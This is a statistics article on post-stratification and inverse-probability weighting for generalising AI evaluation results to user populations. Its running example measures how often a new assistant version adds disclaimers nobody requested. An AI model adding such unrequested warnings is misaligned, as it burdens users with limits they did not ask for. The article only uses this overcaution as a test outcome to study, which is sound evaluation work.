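# Post-stratification and inverse-probability weighting for estimating how AI behaviour generalises across user populations

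## Sample effects and population effects in tests of AI systems

Post-stratification and inverse-probability weighting (IPW) are statistical methods for using a sample to estimate results for a larger population with a different make-up. IPW weights each sampled unit by the inverse of its probability of entering the sample. Post-stratification estimates the result within each group, then averages these estimates according to each group's share of the population. Both methods are relevant to artificial intelligence because developers usually test a system on prompts or volunteers that do not represent its users. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports growing concern that general-purpose benchmarks, such as the question set MMLU, and leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, have this problem. The paper also notes that raters' command of English may affect both whether they drop out of a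 study and what ratings they give, which can distort the results.

The theory behind both methods is the Neyman-Rubin model of experiments. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced its central idea in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s.

### Units, treatments and potential outcomes

A unit is what a researcher samples and measures. In a test of an AI system, it may be a prompt, a conversation or a user.

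For example, a company might suspect that a new version of its assistant adds disclaimers nobody requested. The unit is a user, the treatment is the new version, and the control is the old version. The outcome is one if the reply to the user's first request in the test contains an unrequested disclaimer, and zero otherwise.

Each user then has two potential outcomes, one under each version, regardless of which version the user actually uses. The effect for that user is the outcome under the new version minus the outcome under the old. It equals 1 for a user who gets a disclaimer only under the new version, −1 for a user who gets one only under the old version, and 0 for a user who gets one under both versions or neither.

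Neyman's units were plots of land. *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990, translated from the 1923 Polish paper) assigns each plot an unknown potential yield for every crop variety. A farmer can sow only one variety on a plot, so they see only one of those yields.

The notation assumes that a unit's outcome depends on its own treatment and not on any other unit's, which statisticians call no interference. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, cite vaccination against infectious disease as the classic case where this assumption fails, since one person's vaccine also protects the neighbours. Colleagues who paste an assistant's replies into one another's conversations would break the assumption in a similar way.

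Researchers can't observe individual effects when each unit shows only one outcome, so they estimate averages. *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017), a study of weights in survey experiments, defines two of these. The sample average treatment effect (SATE) is the mean difference between the two potential outcomes over the units in the sample. The population average treatment effect (PATE) is the same mean over every unit in the target population, the stated set of users, prompts or conversations to which the result should apply. *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference* (Imai, King and Stuart, 2008) illustrates the difference with a trial of two breast cancer treatments in 237 women. The SATE is the average effect for those women, but women diagnosed later care about the PATE.

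Stating the target population takes more care for an AI system than for a clinical trial, because the same traffic yields different populations depending on whether the unit is the user or the conversation. Suppose 60% of an assistant's users are newcomers and 40% are developers, and each developer holds ten times as many conversations as each newcomer. Newcomers then account for 13% of conversations. A 10-point effect on newcomers, with no effect on developers, averages 6 points over users and 1.3 points over conversations.

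### The running example

The company's target population is its one million users, who are again 60% newcomers and 40% developers. It recruits 1,000 people for a test through channels that developers often use, and expects about 200 newcomers and 800 developers.

Newcomers and developers are strata. A stratum is a group of units that share a value of a covariate, which is a recorded characteristic that was settled before the treatment. A stratum's population share is the fraction of the target population that belongs to it. The inclusion probability is the chance that a unit of the population enters the sample. For a newcomer, this is 200 in 600,000, or one in 3,000, and for a developer it is 800 in 400,000, or one in 500.

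The share of newcomers who receive an unrequested disclaimer rises from 80% under the old version to 90% under the new one, while the share of developers stays at 5%. Experience is therefore an effect modifier, meaning a covariate whose different values go with different treatment effects. In a second case, the newcomers' rate rises from 20% to 30% and everything else is the same.

| | Newcomers | Developers | Whole population | Expected sample |
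|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 60% | 40% | 100% | – |
| Expected share of the test | 20% | 80% | – | 100% |
| First case, old version | 80% | 5% | 50% | 20% |
| First case, new version | 90% | 5% | 56% | 22% |
| First case, effect | 10 points | 0 | 6 points | 2 points |
| Second case, old version | 20% | 5% | 14% | 8% |
| Second case, new version | 30% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Second case, effect | 10 points | 0 | 6 points | 2 points |

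An overall effect is the average of the stratum effects, weighted by stratum size (Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu, 2012, *Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments*). The population's shares give an effect of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points, while the test's expected shares give 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 points. The SATE will vary around 2 from test to test, because each draw may include more or fewer newcomers, or more or fewer of the users whose replies change.

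The 4-point shortfall follows from a general formula in *Worth Weighting?*. Write πᵢ for the inclusion probability of unit i, π̄ for its average over the population, and Δᵢ for the effect on unit i. Then:

expected sample effect − population effect = population average of (πᵢ/π̄ − 1) × Δᵢ

The bias in the sample's average effect equals the covariance, across the population, between relative inclusion probability and effect. Newcomers are 60% of the population, enter the test at one third of the average rate, and show an effect of 10 points. Developers are the other 40%, enter at twice the average rate, and show no effect. The bias is therefore 0.6 × (1/3 − 1) × 10 + 0.4 × (2 − 1) × 0 = −4 points. The bias disappears if everyone has the same inclusion probability or if the effect is the same for everyone.

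The second case has the same stratum effects as the first, and so the same 6 and 2 points, but experience predicts a disclaimer less well. The two groups are at least 75 points apart under either version in the first case, and 15 to 25 points apart in the second. The size of this gap affects precision but not bias.

### Sampling and assignment

Two separate processes decide what the company sees. Sampling determines who enters the test. Assignment determines which version each tester gets. Imai and colleagues split the error of a simple comparison accordingly:

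PATE − estimate = (PATE − SATE) + (SATE − estimate)

The first bracket is the error from sample selection, and the second is the error from imbalance between the two arms. Assigning each tester to a version by coin toss makes the second bracket zero on average, because neither version systematically gets more favourable testers, but it does not change the first. Drawing testers at random from the whole user base, with equal chances, would make the first bracket zero on average, though not in every draw. A larger test does not by itself reduce the error from sample selection. With 100,000 testers in the same one-to-four proportion, the estimate would still be near 2 points, with less random variation.

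Weighting can remove the part of the selection error that comes from covariates the researcher has recorded. According to Imai and colleagues, it does not remove the part that comes from unrecorded covariates, except to the extent that these are related to the recorded ones. In the running example, weighting by experience can correct the entire gap because the example assumes that experience explains all of it, but in a real test unrecorded covariates may explain some of the gap.

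The name "inverse-probability weighting" can be misleading because statisticians use it for corrections to either treatment assignment or sampling. In *Neymanian inference in randomized experiments* (Chattopadhyay and Imbens, 2024), the weights correct for unequal assignment, using each unit's probability of receiving the treatment. The weights here use the inclusion probability to correct for unequal sampling. The company gives every tester an equal chance of getting either version, so weighting for assignment would give all 1,000 testers the same weight and leave the estimate near 2 points, while weighting for sampling would move it towards 6.

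### Neyman's variance

Suppose the company assigns 500 of its 1,000 testers to each version at random. The natural estimate is the difference in means, which is the disclaimer rate among testers with the new version minus the rate among testers with the old. The average of this estimate over all possible assignments is the SATE. Neyman also worked out how much the estimate varies around the SATE from one assignment to another. His approach is now called design-based inference. It treats outcomes as fixed, and chance comes only from sampling and random assignment. Here the sample is given, so assignment is the only source of chance.

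For n units, with n₁ under the new version and n₀ under the old, the variance is:

Var(difference in means) = S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − Sₑ²/n

S₁² is the variance of the outcomes that all n units would show under the new version, and S₀² is the same variance under the old version. Sₑ² is the variance of the individual effects, which is zero when the new version changes every unit's outcome by the same amount.

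The minus sign means that the variance is smaller when effects vary more from unit to unit, although one might expect such variation to make an experiment noisier. The reason is easier to see in an equivalent form of the formula for two arms of equal size, (S₁² + S₀² + 2C)/n, where C is the covariance between a unit's two potential outcomes. If a tester who would receive a disclaimer from either version is assigned by chance to the new-version arm, that arm's rate goes up, and the old-version arm loses a tester who would have raised its rate. Both changes push the difference in the same direction, and their combined effect is larger when the two potential outcomes agree more closely. With S₁² and S₀² fixed, more variation in effects means less agreement between the potential outcomes, which makes C and the variance smaller.

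### The term that no one can estimate

The company can estimate S₁² from the testers who received the new version and S₀² from the rest, because random assignment makes each group a random sample of all 1,000. It cannot estimate Sₑ², because that requires knowing how the two outcomes vary together across testers, and the company observes only one outcome for each tester.

The running example makes the difficulty concrete. In the expected sample, 220 of the 1,000 testers would receive a disclaimer under the new version and 200 under the old. Two quite different situations fit these totals:

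- The new version gives a disclaimer to 20 newcomers who would not have had one, and nobody loses one. Sₑ² is then about 0.020, and the true standard error, the square root of the variance, is 2.54 points.
- The new version reshuffles its disclaimers. Among newcomers 40 gain one and 20 lose one; among developers 40 gain and 40 lose. Sₑ² is then about 0.140 and the true standard error is 2.29 points.

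Each group's disclaimer rate under each version is the same in both situations. A test that shows each person only one version reveals only those rates, so the company could not work out which situation it is in from any amount of such data. Aronow, Green and Lee (2014) state in *Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments* that, for a finite population, there is generally no unbiased or consistent estimator of the variance. A consistent estimator converges on the true value as the data grow.

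The usual practice is to drop the term and report s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀, where s₁² and s₀² are the variances observed within the two arms. Averaged over assignments, this estimate equals the first two terms of Neyman's formula. The omitted term subtracts a variance, so the estimate is on average too large, or exactly right if all the individual effects are equal. An unlucky assignment can still produce an estimate below the true variance. In the running example, the formula gives a standard error of about 2.58 points in both situations.

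Splawa-Neyman advised researchers to set the correlation between a plot's two potential yields to one, which leads to much the same result. He also warned that this can inflate the standard deviation, so researchers may dismiss a real difference as chance.

Later work recovered some of this lost precision. Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, observed that with yes-or-no outcomes, an effect can be the same for everyone only if it is −1, 0 or 1, so any other average means the effect varies between people. They proved that the omitted term is at least |τ|(1 − |τ|)/(n − 1), where τ is the average effect, and that it equals this minimum exactly when the treatment moves nobody in the direction opposite to the average. In their illustration, with success rates of 75% and 25% in two arms of 20, subtracting the minimum cuts the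 estimated variance by about a third. With the company's 2-point effect, it lowers the standard error only from 2.58 to 2.54 points.

Aronow and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the variance for outcomes of any type. They reanalysed a fundraising experiment with 1,561 subjects, for which the conventional variance estimate was 0.199 squared dollars. The data were compatible with variances from 0.098 to 0.186. The upper bound was 7% below the conventional estimate, a reduction equivalent to adding more than 100 subjects.

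Athey and Imbens note that the upward bias also vanishes when the units are a random sample from an infinite population and the target is the PATE. Drawing n units at random makes the SATE vary around the PATE with variance Sₑ²/n, and adding this variance to Neyman's formula exactly cancels the term he subtracted. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) notes that researchers can then consistently estimate the remaining terms, because the formula no longer contains the variance of individual effects.

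That result would suit an AI company with millions of users if each user were equally likely to be included in the test, but the company's recruits do not meet this condition. The conventional variance is conservative, but that does not correct for unequal inclusion. With 1,000 testers and an estimated effect of 2 points, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 7, which happens to contain the population effect of 6. With 10,000 testers in the same proportions, it runs from about 0.4 to 3.6. This narrower interval is sound for the effect among the testers, but it excludes the true effect among the company's users.

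### Three designs

Evaluators of AI systems collect data in three main ways, and the missing term has a different standing in each.

**Users randomised between two versions.** The company's test has this design, so the analysis above applies directly. We observe each user's outcome under only one version, so we cannot estimate Sₑ², and the conventional variance tends to be too large for the SATE.

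In a paired run, both versions answer the same prompt, so the evaluator observes both outcomes. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) contrasts this with medicine, where a doctor cannot undo a treatment to see the result of another draw. If each version always gave the same answer to a given prompt, a paired run would measure every individual effect, and therefore the SATE, without error.

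Uncertainty about a wider pool of prompts would remain. For a simple random draw from a large pool, the variance from sampling prompts is Sₑ²/n, and a randomised test cannot estimate Sₑ². If 1,000 prompts replaced the company's testers and were drawn from a pool with the same one-to-four mix, the standard error would be about 0.4 points if the new version only adds disclaimers, and about 1.2 points if it reshuffles them as described above. Agreement between the two outcomes reduces the variance here, although it increases the variance when users are randomised.

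Language models do not always answer a prompt the same way. Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from a model's differing answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The potential outcome of a prompt is therefore best understood as its long-run disclaimer rate over many reruns. A single run per version measures that rate with noise, so the observed differences spread more widely than the true effects. Averaging over reruns reduces this extra spread. For HumanEval, a set of 164 coding questions, Wang puts the standard error of a typical difference between two models at 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with pairing and averaging. Pairing and averaging do not change which prompts are in the set, so if newcomers wrote 20% of them, the result still centres on 2 points.

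Many evaluations report how often one version of an AI system does something, without comparing it with anything else. There is no treatment effect and no missing outcome, but the distinction between sample and population still applies. *New Report*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of the questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the broader universe. The wider intervals account for chance variation in which similar questions are drawn, but the mix of those questions may differ from the mix of requests that users send.

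Unequal sampling can bias a single rate far more than a difference between two rates. Subtracting one version's rate from the other's cancels whatever the two have in common, such as newcomers attracting many disclaimers under both. A single rate has no such cancellation, so its bias depends on how inclusion probability varies with the outcome itself. In the first case, the new version's disclaimer rate is 22% in the expected sample and 56% in the population, a gap of 34 percentage points, whereas the effect was off by 4 points. In the second case, the rate is 10% in the expected sample and 20% in the population.

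## The case for inverse-probability weighting

In the running example, an unweighted test puts the new version's disclaimer rate at 22%, when the rate among all users is 56%. Inverse-probability weighting can remove this bias without any model of the outcome. If the company knows each tester's inclusion probability, the correction works on average for any pattern of outcomes, so the company does not need to know which users receive disclaimers or why.

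The argument applies most directly to a probability sample, which, according to *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026), requires a design that defines every possible sample and gives each one a known probability. Every unit must also have some chance of being selected, because no weight can represent a group that never appears in the sample. If researchers have to estimate the weights, the design alone no longer guarantees the result.

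### The Horvitz-Thompson estimator

The relative weight of unit i is wᵢ = π̄/πᵢ, the average inclusion probability divided by the unit's own. A unit with a weight of 2 counts as two units. Newcomers enter the company's test at a third of the average rate and developers at twice the average rate, so their weights are 3 and 0.5.

It is easiest to start with a single rate. Suppose all 1,000 testers use the new version in the first case. In the expected sample, 180 of the 200 newcomers and 40 of the 800 developers receive an unrequested disclaimer. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator adds up the weighted outcomes and divides by the expected sample size, E[n]:

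Horvitz-Thompson estimate = (sum of wᵢyᵢ over the sample) / E[n]

Here that is (180 × 3 + 40 × 0.5)/1,000, or 56%, which is the population rate.

The estimator is unbiased for any outcomes. Unit i enters the sample with probability πᵢ and then contributes wᵢyᵢ, so its average contribution is πᵢ × (π̄/πᵢ) × yᵢ = π̄yᵢ. The inclusion probability πᵢ cancels, so each unit's average contribution is proportional to its outcome. The proof requires no assumption about how outcomes relate to covariates.

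### Dividing by the realised weight

The weakness of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is its variance. If recruitment happened to bring in 220 newcomers instead of 200, with 800 developers as before and the same disclaimer rates in each group, the weighted count of disclaimers would rise to 614 and the estimate to 61.4%. If every reply contained a disclaimer, the same sample would give an estimate of 106%, because the testers' weights add up to 1,060 while the denominator stays at 1,000.

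The Hájek estimator divides by the realised weight instead:

Hájek estimate = (sum of wᵢyᵢ over the sample) / (sum of wᵢ over the sample)

With 220 newcomers, the Hájek estimate is 614/1,060, or 57.9%, and if every reply contained a disclaimer it would be exactly 100%. Extra newcomers now raise both the numerator and the denominator, so much of their effect cancels. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives an extreme example. Ten units all have an outcome of 1. Nine have an inclusion probability of one half, and the tenth has a probability of one in 100,000. If four of the nine are sampled, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 0.8. If the tenth is sampled as well, that estimate jumps to about 10,000, while the Hájek estimate stays at 1.

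*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) writes the Hájek estimate as the Horvitz-Thompson estimate plus a correction. In the example, the realised total weight is 6% above its expected value, so the correction subtracts 6% of the Hájek estimate: 61.4 − 0.06 × 57.9 = 57.9. The gain comes from knowing the expected total weight, which lets the analyst use the discrepancy to cancel part of the error.

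Khan and Ugander also derive large-sample variances for both estimators, assuming that units enter independently. When inclusion probabilities are small, these become:

Horvitz-Thompson variance ≈ (1/E[n]) × population average of wᵢyᵢ²

Hájek variance ≈ (1/E[n]) × population average of wᵢ(yᵢ − μ)²

The first formula uses raw outcomes, and the second uses their deviations from the population mean, μ. In the first case, the standard errors for the new version's rate are 4.0 points with Horvitz-Thompson and 2.1 with Hájek. In the second case, where disclaimers are less common, they are 2.3 and 2.0.

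The Hájek estimator can have a higher variance than the Horvitz-Thompson estimator when high outcomes occur mainly among units with high inclusion probabilities. For example, if only developers received disclaimers, at a rate of 5%, the Horvitz-Thompson standard error would be about 2% smaller. Khan and Ugander propose choosing the denominator from the data and prove that the resulting estimator's large-sample variance is never higher than that of either standard estimator.

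Dividing by a random quantity introduces a small bias. In the example, 20 extra newcomers raise the Hájek estimate by 1.9 points, but 20 too few lower it by 2.2, so the errors do not quite average out. Miratrix and colleagues, in *Worth Weighting?*, give an approximation for independent sampling:

Hájek bias ≈ −Cov(yᵢ, wᵢ) / E[n]

The covariance is taken over the whole population. For the new version in the first case it is 0.51, so the bias with 1,000 testers is about −0.05 points, while the standard error is 2.1 points. The bias shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows. The bias could matter in a small sample if units with very low inclusion probabilities had unusually high or low outcomes.

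### The double-Hájek estimator

To estimate an effect from a paired run, the company could take the weighted mean of the individual effects. When it randomises users between versions, it instead calculates a weighted mean in each arm and subtracts:

double-Hájek estimate = (sum of wᵢyᵢ in the new-version arm)/Z₁ − (sum of wᵢyᵢ in the old-version arm)/Z₀

Z₁ and Z₀ are the total weights of the testers in the two arms. In expectation, each arm has 100 newcomers and 400 developers, with a total weight of 500. In the first case, the weighted rates are 280/500 = 56% under the new version and 250/500 = 50% under the old, which gives the population effect of 6 points.

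Each of the two means has a Hájek bias of about −0.1 points, but subtracting one from the other leaves a bias of only about −0.01. Miratrix and colleagues also construct estimators that are unbiased in both the sampling and the assignment step, but the simplest of these usually has a much higher variance.

An analyst can get the same estimate from ordinary regression software by regressing the outcome on an indicator for the new version, with each tester weighted by wᵢ. The fitted intercept is the weighted mean of the old-version arm, and the coefficient on the indicator is the double-Hájek estimate. The conventional standard error formula for weighted regression assumes that observations with larger weights are more precise. In the first case it would give about 3.2 points, when the true standard error is about 4.3. The basic form of the "robust" standard error, an option in most packages,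 matches the correct formula.

### The variance of the weighted effect

Theorem 4.1 in *Worth Weighting?* gives the approximate variance of the double-Hájek estimator. Let p be the probability that a tester receives the new version, and let μ(1) and μ(0) be the population means under the new and old versions. Then:

Variance ≈ [1/(p E[n])] × population average of wᵢ(yᵢ(1) − μ(1))² + [1/((1 − p) E[n])] × population average of wᵢ(yᵢ(0) − μ(0))²

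The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The weights are known and correct.
- Each unit enters the sample independently, with its own inclusion probability.
- Each sampled unit receives the treatment independently, with the same probability p.
- The population is much larger than the sample, so every inclusion probability is small.

Because the population is large, Miratrix and colleagues can treat the two arms as separate samples from it, so their formula does not include the variance of the individual effects, which Neyman could not estimate. They then approximate the variance of each weighted mean by treating the mean as a ratio of two estimated totals. *Inference with weights* (2025) gives a similar derivation for weights that correct for unequal treatment assignment, also starting from the Horvitz-Thompson variance.

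To estimate the variance from data, the analyst sums wᵢ²(yᵢ − weighted mean)² within each arm, divides by the square of that arm's total weight, and adds the two results. The weight is squared here but not in the population formula, because units with large weights are under-represented in the sample. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses Hájek-type means to score language models for a stated mix of deployment requests, and also squares the weights in its variance calculations.

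In the first case, with 500 testers expected in each arm, the calculation is as follows:

- Under the new version, the average squared deviation from 56% is 0.206 for newcomers and 0.308 for developers. The weighted population average is 0.6 × 3 × 0.206 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.308 = 0.432.
- Under the old version, it is 0.25 for both groups, and the weighted average is 0.5.
- The variance is 0.432/500 + 0.5/500 = 0.00186, so the standard error is about 4.3 points.

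The same calculation gives about 3.8 points in the second case. In the first case, weighting raises the standard error by two thirds, from about 2.6 points for the unweighted estimate. The average increase was about one third in the survey experiments that Miratrix and colleagues analysed.

A common summary of this loss is the survey statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the company it equals 1,000²/(200 × 3² + 800 × 0.5²) = 500, half the number of testers. An equal-probability sample of 500 would have standard errors of 4.5 and 3.3 points in the two cases, compared with the actual 4.3 and 3.8. The measure is only a rough guide because it ignores outcomes. It understates the loss in the second case because the newcomers, who carry the large weights, have much more variable outcomes than the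 developers.

Chance imbalance between the arms contributes to these standard errors, because the weights correct for the company's recruitment but do not balance the two arms. Suppose the new-version arm receives 110 newcomers and 390 developers, and the old-version arm receives 90 newcomers and 410 developers. Even if each group shows exactly its expected disclaimer rates, the double-Hájek estimate in the first case is 10.8 points.

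With 1,000 testers and an estimate of 6 points, the 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to 14.5. This includes zero, so it can't establish that the new version adds disclaimers. With 10,000 testers the interval runs from 3.3 to 8.7 and, unlike the unweighted interval, contains the true effect.

Miratrix and colleagues show the same contrast in a simulation with 10,000 units, in which sampling probabilities, outcomes and effects are strongly related. The true effect is 32.6. Over repeated samples of 500, the unweighted estimate averages 40.4, and its 95% intervals contain the true effect only 30% of the time. The double-Hájek estimate averages 32.6, and its intervals contain the true effect 95% of the time, although its standard error is 3.9, compared with 3.1 for the unweighted estimate.

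If the weights are wrong, the estimate can be far from the population effect. But because random assignment does not depend on the weights, the weighted comparison still estimates the effect in a hypothetical population with the make-up that the weights imply. A clear effect there is evidence that the treatment changes outcomes for some units.

### Probabilities that the analyst chooses

The company's sampling probabilities depend on who volunteers. The case for weighting is stronger when analysts set the probabilities themselves, because the weights are then known by design. Analysts can also sample the most informative units more often and use the weights to correct for the oversampling.

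Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses inverse-probability weighting to estimate the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. It estimates a single rate, not the effect of a treatment. Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would contain few of them. Meta has this difficulty with its *prevalence metric*, and can give only an upper limit for types of violation that users very seldom see.

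Pinterest's existing safety models give each item a risk score. The system draws an item with probability pⱼ, which is proportional to:

(number of views)^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The constant ε is small and positive, so every item has some chance of selection. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the sample favours widely viewed and high-risk items, and Pinterest sets both to 1. A large language model then labels the sampled items against the written policy. If Cⱼ is the number of views and Yⱼ is 1 for a violating item and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

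prevalence = (sum of CⱼYⱼ/pⱼ) / (sum of Cⱼ/pⱼ)

This is a Hájek-type ratio. With Pinterest's settings, the views cancel from each item's weight, leaving it inversely proportional to the risk score plus ε. An item scored 0.9 therefore counts about one ninth as much as an item scored 0.1.

When Pinterest sampled by the score as well as by views, the share of violating items in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share from sampling by views alone in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items and drew samples of 10,000. Using the score, with γ = 1, made the 95% interval about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone.

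When the score became a much worse guide to violations in the simulation, the interval widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. The score affects only which items the system labels, and the weights account for that whether or not the score is accurate. Low bias despite a poor predictor is the main practical benefit of a method that needs no outcome model.

Weighting does not correct labelling errors. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the language model catches nine in ten real violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, the measured rate will be about 90% too high. When the system draws items without replacement, it approximates the sampling probabilities from a stored threshold, so they are slightly inexact.

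Pinterest uses the same samples in its A/B experiments, which compare versions of the product. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) explains that most items have low scores. Without oversampling, a sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than 200 items in each of the higher score ranges, too few to measure their violation rates well.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an audit of security flaws in "skills" (add-on packages for AI agents), uses a simpler design. It drew half its sample from each of two marketplaces, although one held 64.4% of the skills and the other 35.6%. Dividing population share by sample share gives weights of 1.29 and 0.71. The audit also oversampled skills that include scripts, which make up 11.5% of the 31,132 skills, and weighted for this too.

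### When a few weights dominate

The main objection to weighting is that a few units can determine the result. Suppose that 50,000 of the company's million users are hard to reach, and that each has a one-in-50,000 chance of entering the test. The company should expect one such tester, with a weight of 50. That person makes up about a tenth of the weight in their arm, so one disclaimer moves the arm's rate by about 10 points. There is also a 37% chance that no one from this group enters. The estimate then omits the group, and the estimated standard error doesn't reflect the omission. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is still unbiased over all possible samples, but this doesn't help much when the company runs only one test.

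The same problem appears in the Pinterest simulation, where the analysts control the design. Raising γ from 1 to 4 increased the share of violations in the sample from 1.9% to 20%. It also made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because violations with low scores still entered the sample occasionally and carried very large weights. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the actual sample size. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

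One way to handle extreme weights is to trim them, usually by replacing any weight above a threshold with the threshold itself. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a study of consumer panels simulated with language models, caps weights at their 1st and 99th percentiles, which introduces a small bias but reduces variance substantially. The effect of trimming on bias depends on the setting. In the simulations of *On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting* (2024), trimming at the 95th percentile reduced bias when the extreme weights came from treatment assignment. It did not help when they came from the timing of observations, though it did little harm.

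Other work is less favourable. *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (2022) warns that standard trimming often leaves a bias that persists in large samples, and that analysts choose the threshold subjectively. *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (2018) finds that even with the threshold that best balances bias and variance, the estimates are not centred on the target, so ordinary confidence intervals are misplaced. It also shows that very small probabilities can make the estimates' distribution non-normal, which undermines these intervals with or without trimming.

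Trimming adds no bias to an estimated effect if the heavily weighted units respond to the treatment like everyone else, but then the weights were not needed to remove bias. In the running example, only newcomers respond, so capping their weight at 2 lowers the average estimate from 6 points to 5. The table compares capping with other ways of reducing the influence of large weights in the first case. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and chance variation.

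| Approach | Average estimate | Standard error, 1,000 recruits | Typical error, 1,000 recruits | Typical error, 10,000 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 3 and 0.5 | 6 points | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Newcomers' weight capped at 2 | 5 points | 4.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Surplus developers discarded | 6 points | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Recruitment in population proportions | 6 points | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

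Capping helps slightly with 1,000 recruits and hurts with 10,000, because a larger test reduces the standard error but leaves the 1-point bias unchanged.

Discarding developers until the sample matches the population makes every weight equal but loses about two thirds of the data. Miratrix and colleagues describe a milder version of this at survey firms, which may recruit 1,400 people and deliver only the 1,000 who best match the population. They advise researchers to ask for the original data, because the full sample would allow a more precise estimate even though its weights look more extreme.

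Better sampling is the more effective response. Better analysis of the experiment can reduce the error from random assignment, but the error from sample selection depends mainly on how researchers draw the sample. Miratrix and colleagues therefore recommend making inclusion probabilities more equal. For the company, this means recruiting 600 newcomers and 400 developers, which cuts the standard error from 4.3 to 3.2 points in the first case and from 3.8 to 2.4 in the second.

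Unequal sampling can give more precise estimates than equal sampling, as Pinterest's results show. It improves precision when it favours units whose outcomes vary most, but reduces it when it leaves those units with large weights. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this idea to rare harmful replies from a language model. It uses importance sampling, which draws some outputs more often than the model would produce them and gives them lower weights to compensate. For most requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 of these samples agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

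Better sampling has drawbacks too. The company would have to find three times as many newcomers, who may be harder to recruit than developers. To favour informative units, it would also need to know something about them before sampling, as Pinterest does from its risk scores. A sample designed for one behaviour may be inefficient for another. For example, oversampling users who are likely to receive unrequested disclaimers would leave large weights on everyone else, including those most likely to receive a wrong answer.

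## The case for post-stratifying on covariates that predict the outcome

Weighting does not correct chance imbalance between the arms. With 110 newcomers on the new version and 90 on the old, the double-Hájek estimate was 10.8 points instead of the correct 6. Post-stratification gives 6 because it compares newcomers with newcomers and developers with developers, then averages the two differences, weighted by population share. Extra newcomers in one arm only make that arm's newcomer rate slightly more precise.

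### The estimator

In each stratum k, the estimated effect is the mean outcome of the units with the new version minus the mean outcome of the units with the old version. Then:

post-stratified estimate = sum over strata of (share of stratum k × estimated effect in stratum k)

Weighting the two groups by their shares of the sample (20% newcomers, 80% developers) gives an estimate of the SATE, about 2 points, while weighting them by their shares of the population (60% newcomers, 40% developers) gives an estimate of the PATE, 6 points.

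A company that does not know its population shares can estimate them from the weights. In *Worth Weighting?*, Miratrix and colleagues estimate each stratum's share by dividing the total weight of its sampled units by the total weight of the sample, then calculate a double-Hájek estimate within each stratum. If everyone in a stratum has the same weight, as in the running example, the weighted means are ordinary means. If weights vary within a stratum, the small Hájek bias returns, and it can be larger than the bias for the whole sample because it depends on the number of units in the stratum.

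Weights within strata matter when the strata do not explain who entered the test. Suppose the company stratified by language, and language was unrelated to experience. Every language group would then contain the same surplus of developers, so unweighted means within the groups would leave the estimate near 2 points, even with perfect data on its users' languages. Strata that predict the outcome improve precision, but they correct for uneven recruitment only if they also account for differences in inclusion probability or the analyst applies weights within them.

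### The exact variance

In their paper on post-stratification, Miratrix and colleagues derive the variance of the estimate when its target is the SATE, treating each stratum as a small experiment. Stratum k contains nₖ of the n units, with n₁ₖ under the new version and n₀ₖ under the old. Because the experimenter draws the new-version units from the stratum without replacement, the mean outcome of those units has variance S₁ₖ² × n₀ₖ/(n₁ₖnₖ), where S₁ₖ² is the variance of the outcomes that all nₖ units would show under the new version. The same reasoning applies to the old version.

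If assignment ignored the strata, n₁ₖ and n₀ₖ vary from one assignment to the next, so the overall variance depends on the average of their ratio. Write β₁ₖ for the expected value of n₀ₖ/n₁ₖ, β₀ₖ for the expected value of n₁ₖ/n₀ₖ, and Cₖ for the covariance between a unit's two potential outcomes within the stratum. Then:

Var(post-stratified) = (1/n) × sum over strata of (nₖ/n) × (β₁ₖS₁ₖ² + β₀ₖS₀ₖ² + 2Cₖ)

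With one stratum and equal arms, both ratios are 1 and this becomes Neyman's (S₁² + S₀² + 2C)/n. The stratum variances add because the random assignments in different strata are independent once the numbers in each arm are known.

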